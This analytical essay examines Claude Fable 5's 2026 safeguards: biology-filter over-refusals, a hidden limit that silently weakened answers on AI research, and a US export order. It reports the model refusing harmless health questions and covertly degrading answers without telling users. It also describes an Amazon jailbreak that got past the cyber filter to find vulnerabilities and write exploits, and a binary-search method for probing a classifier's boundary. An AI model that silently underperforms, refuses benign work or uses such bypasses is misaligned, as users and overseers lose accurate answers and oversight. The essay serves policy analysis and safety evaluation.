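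People asking about symptoms or studying biology benefited most, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Fable 5 continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If the tests used similar requests before and after the change, the second filter diverts about 15 of every 100 biology requests that the first one diverted. By Anthropic's later standard, at least 85 of the 100 did not need diverting. Some of the other 15 are probably harmless too, because the company kept a safety margin, though a smaller one.

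A month later Anthropic described the figure differently, writing that the new safeguards fire 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests had made up 60% of the original fallbacks and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by only 51%. Both descriptions can be accurate only if nearly all the original fallbacks were elementary questions. That's quite possible, since far more people ask about symptoms than about virology, but it would mean that the first filter was triggered mostly by people who posed almost no risk.

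The difficulty of telling vaccine work from weapons work doesn't explain those blocks, because explaining a cholesterol test would do little to help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic again argues from speed, saying that a better filter would have delayed the launch "by weeks or months". I think that justifies a rough filter, given how few users ask about biology, but not necessarily one this rough. Anthropic had run biology classifiers for years and could presumably have exempted the most common health questions from the start. It may have feared that attackers would disguise dangerous requests as health questions, but it would have had the same reason for caution in August.

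Users noticed a mismatch between the stated danger and the questions Fable 5 refused. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers as soon as they learned of the rerouting. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some sessions stopped mid-task. One user joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" even after the revision.

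Outsiders can't tell whether the new filter also lets dangerous requests through more often. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. But it gave no rate of missed requests for either version, and the experts it mentions commented on the changes rather than trying to bypass the finished filter. The 85% fall in fallbacks could mean that the classifier became more discerning or just more lenient.

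An independent tester could distinguish the two by running the same dangerous requests through both versions. The tester would need many requests, because 100 would barely be enough to tell a filter that misses 1% of them from one that misses 3%. The tester would also need to keep the requests secret and get the old classifier from Anthropic. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could do this and publish only the two miss rates.

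Even a perfect score on direct requests wouldn't show that the filter is as secure as before. With a smaller safety margin, a jailbreak that gets an attacker only slightly past the filter is more likely to reach something dangerous. The revision was probably still worth making, considering how many people it helped, but it likely weakened security to some degree.

### Access for professional biologists

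At launch, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers would be able to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". The programme would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Anthropic eventually set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which is slower and more cautious. As of September, it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, and expected to open applications to other scientists soon. Members get more permissive versions of the Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research rather than with its biology safeguards removed. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Vetted life scientists can now apply for its successor, Mythos 5.2.

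Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), published in late August, offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. A biologist who accepted would still have had no access to Fable 5 for research.

OpenAI offers two routes, both for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites them to apply to use OpenAI's main models for legitimate work in the life sciences. OpenAI asks about the organisation and its plans, and considers its biosafety and security controls. Approved organisations get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with making weapons and monitors for abuse.

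The other route is GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can request it, but only approved users get access. OpenAI has offered it to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A European laboratory could therefore apply for OpenAI's specialised model while Anthropic's was open only to Americans.

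Vetting organisations makes more sense in biology than in computer security. A security researcher can work alone with only a laptop, but most experimental biology requires a laboratory. A laboratory with biosafety rules and colleagues who would notice strange work also provides some protection. This approach works less well for independent computational biologists, who may have neither a laboratory nor an employer.

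It also does little to stop insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would presumably have passed any check on his employer and his reasons for studying the disease.

Monitoring is supposed to help with people like that. By default, Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days, as it does for Fable 5. That is long enough to catch somebody who splits a dangerous question into pieces over an afternoon. But a biological project could take many months, and unless Anthropic spots something early, it will have deleted the records of the first steps before later steps make their purpose clear.

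Thirty days is also a long time for a drug company to leave the details of an unpublished molecule with another business. Anthropic doesn't mention extending the cybersecurity programme's zero-retention exemption to life scientists. Its planned system would store records in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leave any human review to the customer. That would protect trade secrets well, but a company's own staff would be the first to investigate a colleague's suspicious activity.

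### Delayed research and the risk of catastrophe

The filter holds back research that could be valuable. In one study, Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by around ten times, and nine of 14 targets yielded strong candidates. When outside laboratories tested designs by Mythos 5.1 against 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical.

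These gains come at an early stage, though, and a candidate drug still needs years of laboratory work and clinical trials, so designing it ten times faster doesn't bring it to patients ten times sooner. Researchers can also use other models. On one of Anthropic's protein design tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at 79.1%. For that kind of work, scientists may lose more from the filters on Opus than from being denied Mythos.

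A rough calculation shows how much the case for the filter depends on the chance of a pandemic. Suppose that giving every biologist full access would save 10,000 lives a year by bringing treatments forward, and that a pandemic started with the model's help would kill 10 million people. Expected deaths equal lives saved if open access adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such a pandemic. If it adds only 1 in 100,000, the filter leads to 100 times as many deaths as it prevents.

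A trial of a few hundred people is too small to distinguish those two probabilities. Anthropic holds that the potential for catastrophe justifies caution under that uncertainty. Its supporters could add that research can catch up after a delay, while nobody can undo a pandemic. They would be right about the research, but it would come too late for patients who die during the delay.

If the verification programme admitted the scientists responsible for 80% of the benefit, the filter would lead to 2,000 lives lost a year instead of 10,000. Blocking everyone else would then be justified if their access added a risk of 1 in 5,000, provided the vetting kept attackers out. On these assumptions, how quickly Anthropic admits researchers matters as much as how accurate its filter is. Three months after promising access within weeks, Anthropic was still enrolling its first participants.

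A delay also helps defenders less in biology than in software, because they can't patch the human body and need years to prepare vaccines, treatments and better disease surveillance. If open-weight models catch up in biology within months, as they have in other fields, the filter on Fable 5 will stop keeping these capabilities out of reach long before those defences are ready.

That is a reason to work on protections that don't depend on any one model, such as having synthetic DNA sellers check customers' orders. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, wants the US government to build the capacity to test for biological risk, so that officials can anticipate a dangerous jump in ability. It notes that some newer models score lower than older ones only because their makers added refusals. But scores are rising overall, even when SecureBio counts every refusal as a failure.

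## The hidden limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology filter stopped a request, the user saw a notice and got an answer from Opus 4.8. But for a short time in June 2026, when a request seemed to concern the development of frontier AI models, Anthropic deliberately reduced Fable 5's ability to answer it and did not notify the user.

### What Anthropic disclosed

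Anthropic described the limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card it published on 9 June. It has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes much of the original. The limit covered "requests targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were building the software for a model's first and largest stage of training, spreading training across many computers, and designing chips for machine learning.

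Anthropic named three ways of weakening the answers: altering the prompt before the model read it, shifting the model's internal activations in a chosen direction with a set of numbers called a steering vector, or changing its behaviour through parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected little other effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its statement that Claude would "still respond helpfully". Anthropic found that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with apparent signs of distress, and fixed the problem before the launch.

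It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, 3% would.

The launch announcement didn't mention any of this. In it, Anthropic said its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8. Customers who read only the announcement would have assumed that Anthropic would always tell them when a safeguard had changed their answer.

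### The separate filter on distillation

Some press accounts confused the hidden limit with the distillation filter, which was visible from the first day. WinBuzzer (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had apologised for invisible "anti-distillation safeguards".

The distillation filter is meant to detect people who collect Claude's answers to train another model, whatever the answers are about. A company could, for example, distil Fable 5 by asking it thousands of questions about contract law. The hidden limit instead applied to people who wanted help with AI development, even if they never trained a model on Claude's answers.

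Anthropic says it added the distillation filter because copying could spread nearly frontier-level abilities to developers who release them without safeguards. It says it has found large-scale attempts at such copying in authoritarian countries. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, thinks Anthropic has published too few facts for outsiders to fully believe its claims. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he guesses that distillers use jailbreaks to get the model's written-out reasoning, and that Anthropic couldn't stop this completely without making the model less intelligent.

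A visible fallback also helps distillers a little, because they can throw away the answers that came from Opus 4.8. Hidden weakening would have contaminated their training data. At launch, Anthropic accepted this disadvantage for distillation but not for AI research.

### Why Anthropic wanted the limit

The main safety reason was the pace of AI development. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who would build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Five days before the launch, it had published an essay on how much of its own research AI was doing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic argued in the essay that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but indicated that it wouldn't pause alone.

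The company also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which already ban using Claude to develop competing models. Those terms mostly restrain people who intend to follow them or fear a lawsuit. Anthropic wrote that a technical limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It later added a national security reason, saying it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

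Anthropic's own tests only partly support the fear of acceleration. The company judged the model nowhere near able to replace its researchers and saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR, an outside group that tests AI systems, gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

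But a model can help researchers without replacing them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, made the training about 70 times faster on average, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8 and 51 times for the older Opus 4.7. Restricting Fable 5 would therefore withhold some useful help, but Anthropic's earlier models already provided a good deal of it, and a large rival also has its own models. Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of Fable 5's uplift, which is its improvement over all of these models.

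### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives". It chose the invisible one for this reason, but says "that was the wrong tradeoff".

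Anthropic dropped the secrecy, but Fable 5 still wouldn't help with frontier AI development, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives, as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Soon afterwards, one reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader found the work high-quality and wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

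### Weakened answers that looked like normal ones

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objected that the limit could "silently damage all sorts of work, including some of my own". Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notice to the user.

The objection is strong because a hidden mistake can cost far more than a visible one. Suppose an engineer asks for help with a training run that costs $1 million. If Fable 5 refuses, she loses a few minutes and tries another model. If it gives her code that works but wastes 10% of the computing time, she loses $100,000 and has no reason to look for the cause.

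She also can't report the error. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that complaints about wrongly blocked requests had helped Anthropic improve its earlier filters. With a hidden limit, Anthropic would have had to find false positives without user reports, and the limit's scope could have grown without anyone outside noticing.

The low rate of 0.03% doesn't resolve this, because nobody could tell whether they were affected. Mowshowitz, who otherwise defends Anthropic's right to restrict such work, argues that the suspicion does more damage than the weakening. In his view, openly sending ten times as many requests to Opus 4.8 would be better than leaving half of all organisations to worry about every odd answer on machine learning.

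Some critics called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic had said the policy would make answers less effective, which isn't the same as planting errors in them, though a user might not be able to tell the difference. Mowshowitz also notes that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects without saying so each time. But this is harder to detect in AI research, because an engineer can't see that a better design for her training run existed, whereas a reader can usually see that a love scene is tamer than requested.

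### Tests that outsiders couldn't interpret

Understanding AI reports critics' worries that academic researchers might have been unable to benchmark Fable 5 properly. This would have mattered little for tests of law or medicine, but tests of AI research would have understated the model's ability. A government relying on those results could have underestimated how fast AI was speeding up its own development.

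The visible filters also lower scores, but they don't cause this problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts involved a switch to Opus 4.8, so readers knew the likely reason for the gap. With a hidden limit, outside testers would have seen a lower score without knowing whether the model or the safeguard was responsible.

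Anthropic could avoid this problem for evaluators it chose. METR, for instance, tested an early version of Mythos 5. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access to the full model is less independent than one who can buy it.

Safety researchers had a similar difficulty, because studying how training shapes a model's behaviour often means training models. The essay on LessWrong reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author spoke to could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 refused legitimate safety research less often than any model it had tested before, but a count of refusals would not include answers that a hidden limit had weakened.

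### A safety reason that also helps the business

Anthropic would benefit commercially if its rivals progressed more slowly. Ball wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert called the policy market entrenchment. Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" later in the system card.

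The safety argument can be true even if Anthropic also has a commercial motive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is entitled to both motives, and few companies would want to help a competitor copy their product. But Anthropic gains from the restriction whether or not the danger is real, so outsiders have more reason to ask for evidence of the danger.

The choice of whom to restrict also fits a commercial motive better than a pure safety one. If Anthropic only wanted to avoid helping developers with poor safeguards, it could have exempted those with good ones, or university groups too small to build a frontier model. In its launch announcement, it promised vetted access for cybersecurity and biology but mentioned none for AI research. The ban in its terms also covers competitors however careful they are. However, Anthropic may not have had time to set up a fair way of judging its rivals' safety,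 and a competitor would have good reason to distrust Anthropic as the judge.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's project to develop an AI scientist, argued more broadly that concentrating AI research abilities slows science. He imagined Claude telling someone who uses AI to study Alzheimer's disease that it was "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part of it". The limit covered the development of frontier language models, so it didn't formally apply to such work. But a laboratory training a large model on protein data may ask the same questions as a language model developer about spreading the work across many chips. Anthropic claimed very few false positives but didn't publish a rate, so outsiders couldn't check how often the classifier mistook scientific work for language model development.

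### The use Anthropic kept for itself

Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their own work, including research on AI. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that this arrangement was the opposite of the safe path, since the leading company would advance the frontier while holding everyone else back. He proposed reversing the rule, so that the company with the best model could not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. He said that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn’t advance".

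The proposal wouldn't work as he describes. A company just behind Anthropic could use Fable 5 to build a better model than Anthropic's, which would advance the frontier. The new leader would have to stop using its own model for research, and the next company could overtake it in the same way. More companies would end up close to the frontier, which might make the race more intense.

His criticism still holds even though his remedy fails. If AI-assisted research is dangerous because it speeds up progress, it is also dangerous when the company with the strongest model does it. Anthropic could answer that it has better safeguards than its rivals, but it made that comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

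One danger Anthropic considers in its risk assessment is that Claude might develop bad motives and undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic judged this unlikely, partly because it now gave those developers less incentive to use Fable 5 for their research. But at launch, Anthropic was itself making Claude do worse work for them.

### Why a visible filter has to be broader

Anthropic's technical argument for secrecy has some merit. If 1,000 wordings of a forbidden request are ranked from most blatant to most innocent-looking, and a filter blocks every wording more blatant than a certain point, a user who sees each block can find that point in about ten tries by testing the middle wording and halving the range each time. The UK's AI Security Institute has published an automated attack that works on a similar principle, changing prompts step by step according to whether the classifier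 flags them.

Once attackers know where the boundary is, they word their requests to fall just beyond it, so the company needs a wider safety margin and blocks more harmless requests.

Hidden weakening makes the search much slower. If code from Fable 5 worked 60% of the time at full strength and 50% when weakened, an attacker would need roughly 400 answers to each wording to tell the two apart reliably. Testing ten wordings would then take about 4,000 requests instead of ten.

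A well-funded laboratory could afford 4,000 requests, but a doctoral student who just wants to know whether an answer is trustworthy probably couldn't. Anthropic might notice the laboratory's pattern of requests. Even so, the secrecy hinders the determined rivals Anthropic was most worried about less than it hinders ordinary researchers, who weren't trying to get round anything.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the question of why, if secrecy makes a filter more robust, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, which it considered an urgent danger. Anthropic's explanation suggests that it used secrecy for AI research because it hadn't had time to build a robust visible filter. Secretly weakening the model would also be reckless in cybersecurity, because the model might miss a vulnerability and lead a defender to conclude that the code was safe.

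### What a company could reasonably keep secret

Anthropic disclosed that the limit existed, what it covered and roughly how it worked. It hid only whether the limit had affected a particular answer. A defender could say that customers had fair warning and could take their AI research to another company.

That defence would be stronger if Anthropic had put the warning in the launch announcement. It would still be incomplete, because researchers can't tell from a general warning which results to check. The warning in the system card also reduced the benefit of secrecy, since a rival that read it knew to test for weakened answers.

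A company has a much better case for hiding how its filter reaches a decision. Tax authorities often keep secret how they choose which returns to audit, because cheats would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. But they tell taxpayers the rules and notify anyone who owes more, and the taxpayer can dispute the notice. An AI company could likewise keep its classifier's training data and exact thresholds secret while letting an outside auditor measure the errors and telling users about every answer it weakens.

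As a compromise, Anthropic could send each customer a monthly list of weakened answers, since it keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days. An attacker who needed ten rounds of feedback would wait ten months instead of an afternoon. Honest researchers would learn which results to redo, but they might already have spent a month building on them. That delay might be acceptable if immediate notice would help somebody cause serious harm. It is hard to justify for AI research, because Anthropic was itself uncertain how severe the risk was and could send the request to Opus 4.8 instead of weakening the answer.

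## The US order to cut off foreign users in June 2026

Anthropic itself chose the limits on Fable 5's help with cybersecurity, biology and AI research. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government also barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, but by then it was also influencing who could use OpenAI's newest model.

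### Eighteen days of export controls

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filter. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the model's safeguards to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this at a congressional hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

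The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Checking every subscriber's passport would have taken time and wouldn't have been enough. US export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign, so a passport alone can't show who counts as a foreign user. Many people also use a model without having an account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the restriction could cover any internal tool, sales platform or automated agent that passes requests to the model. A company with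 such a tool would have to know the nationality of everyone who might use it.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions that weekend. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies then got access to the model. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

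### What the government explained

Lutnick's letter justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It also named two legal powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over exports that might serve foreign military intelligence.

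But it didn't say what the models could do for such a service, or why a risk from a few countries required a ban on all foreigners. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. That makes the missing explanation more important, because something must have changed officials' minds within three days.

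On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler covered little of this when he testified a month later. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it because the law didn't require a review.

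The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers while the model stays on the server. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

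The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on Claude's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export of the source.

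Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided the question in its case.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had found nothing that required Fable 5. It gave the same material to weaker models and found that several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration exploit. Kimi is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so Chinese military intelligence had little need of Fable 5 to find these flaws.

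The Center for AI Safety gave this argument for the government's position. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily bypass those safeguards, the public effectively has the model without them.

Both arguments can be right. Anthropic's comparison shows that the answers in the report were harmless, but it doesn't show how much more the same technique could have extracted. It's still worth finding out whether the technique could produce dangerous answers.

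To find out, testers would have to use the technique on tasks that weaker models can't do. Firefox exploits would be a good choice, since Mythos 5 writes them far more reliably than Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 with the bypass scored close to Opus 4.8, that would mean the filter was still blocking the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, while a score close to Mythos 5's would mean the government had good reason to worry. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in the Amazon report.

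The multi-step jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found is better evidence for the government, but it was too unreliable to give people the equivalent of a model without safeguards. On the published evidence, Commerce had grounds to demand quick tests and a repair, but not to shut down a product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people could use.

A bypass of Fable 5's filter also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which didn't have that filter in the first place.

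### A scale for jailbreaks

The trouble arose partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a company or government should act. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As described in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

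An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it is easy to use and widely known. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

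The Amazon technique would probably be CJS-0 on this scale, since other models could do everything the researchers demonstrated. The scale is weakest here, because a new technique tried only on easy flaws will score zero even if it would also work on hard ones. The assessor would need to test the technique on harder flaws, but has little reason to, since the scoring stops at zero. Anthropic could fix this by requiring a test on hard tasks before anyone records a zero.

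Capability gain is measured against what other tools can do, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 counts as less severe once another company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. This correctly measures added harm, but if every company judges its own jailbreaks this way, each can use the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own.

The companies drafting the scale also benefit from low scores. Amazon, for instance, reported this bypass but sells Claude through its cloud service. An outside body could do the scoring instead, but someone would still have to decide at which level a government may take a model off the market.

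### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks techniques nobody has reported yet. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic didn't say how much more.

Anthropic said the technique had given access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that many other models can do. Blocking it therefore prevented almost no harm, and it caused more interruptions for programmers. The main benefit was that Anthropic could restore access to its model.

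According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. So the department's experts apparently thought well of safeguards that the department had found inadequate. They may have tested the safeguards only after the order, or thought them strong but not strong enough for this model. The department hasn't published an assessment that would let us check.

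Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and staff to help with the testing. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It promised research teams and computing power for shared government priorities, and help developing a voluntary industry-wide standard.

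Some of Anthropic's promises continue nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and early testing by people outside the company improves safety. But Anthropic made them after the government had shown that it could shut off the company's best product on a Friday evening. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

### From a voluntary framework to approved partners

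President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models ten days before the Lutnick letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

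Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes all this as voluntary and says it authorises no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't have lawfully created one without authority from Congress.

OpenAI was the first company to release a major model under the new arrangement. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration gave the "green light" for a wider release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

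CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 17 July that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, this meant Anthropic and OpenAI needed approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

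The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. An official can object to a name on a list without formally refusing it, and a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's model is unlikely to ignore the objection. With that threat behind it, the programme is voluntary only in a technical sense. Asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

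Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it to a handful of large companies, but didn't publish it. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that neither condition was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be exempt from review, but smaller developers of these models fear that customers will prefer products the government has approved.

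The secrecy continued into the autumn. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place among the trusted partners as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", while companies struggled to understand the programme. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still couldn't say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. By then Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing applicants for Anthropic's top cybersecurity tier.

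Keeping the list of dangerous abilities secret makes some sense, because publishing the NSA's tests could help developers train models to pass them and could reveal what the agency fears most. But this doesn't justify hiding how a hospital or a software company becomes a trusted partner, because an attacker would learn little from a rule that applicants must, for example, maintain widely used software and have a security team.

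### Nationality and ownership as signs of risk

If the danger was that hackers could get past Fable 5's filter, American hackers were as dangerous as foreign ones. Commerce probably singled out foreigners because it was using an export law, and Americans who use an American model inside the United States aren't exporting anything.

Nationality is an extremely imprecise way to identify spies. Suppose Fable 5 had 100 million foreign users, of whom 1,000 worked for a hostile military intelligence service. The order would cut off 99,999 other people for each spy, and any American the service had recruited would keep access.

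Even the 1,000 might not stay out for long. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, so spies there must already be hiding their location or using someone else's account. An intelligence service that can do that can probably borrow an identity too. A nationality check would make the spies' work harder, but it would be a much bigger obstacle to an honest engineer in Toronto.

The usual reason for treating disclosure to a foreign employee as an export is that knowledge can't be taken back. An engineer who has studied the plans of a jet engine still knows what she learned after she returns home. A user of a hosted model keeps only its answers, and the company can close her account at any time. Some answers, such as a working exploit, would still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, but filtering or limiting those answers would address that more directly than cutting off foreign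 users.

Nationality also differs from the other signals companies use because users can do little to change it. A researcher who fails Anthropic's test for Red Team Access can register a company, earn a certificate or publish a discovery. Under the order, a Canadian researcher with an excellent record could show she was trustworthy only through a licence that Anthropic would have to request.

The government soon stopped relying on nationality. On 26 June it let foreign employees of trusted partners use Mythos 5, presumably because it trusted their employers to supervise them. On 30 June it let all foreigners use Fable 5 because the filter had improved.

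In September 2025, Anthropic had imposed a different restriction, based on company ownership. It banned companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere. It argued that such companies may face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The ban applied to a company's employees whatever their nationality, so a Chinese citizen who worked for a French bank could still use Claude at work.

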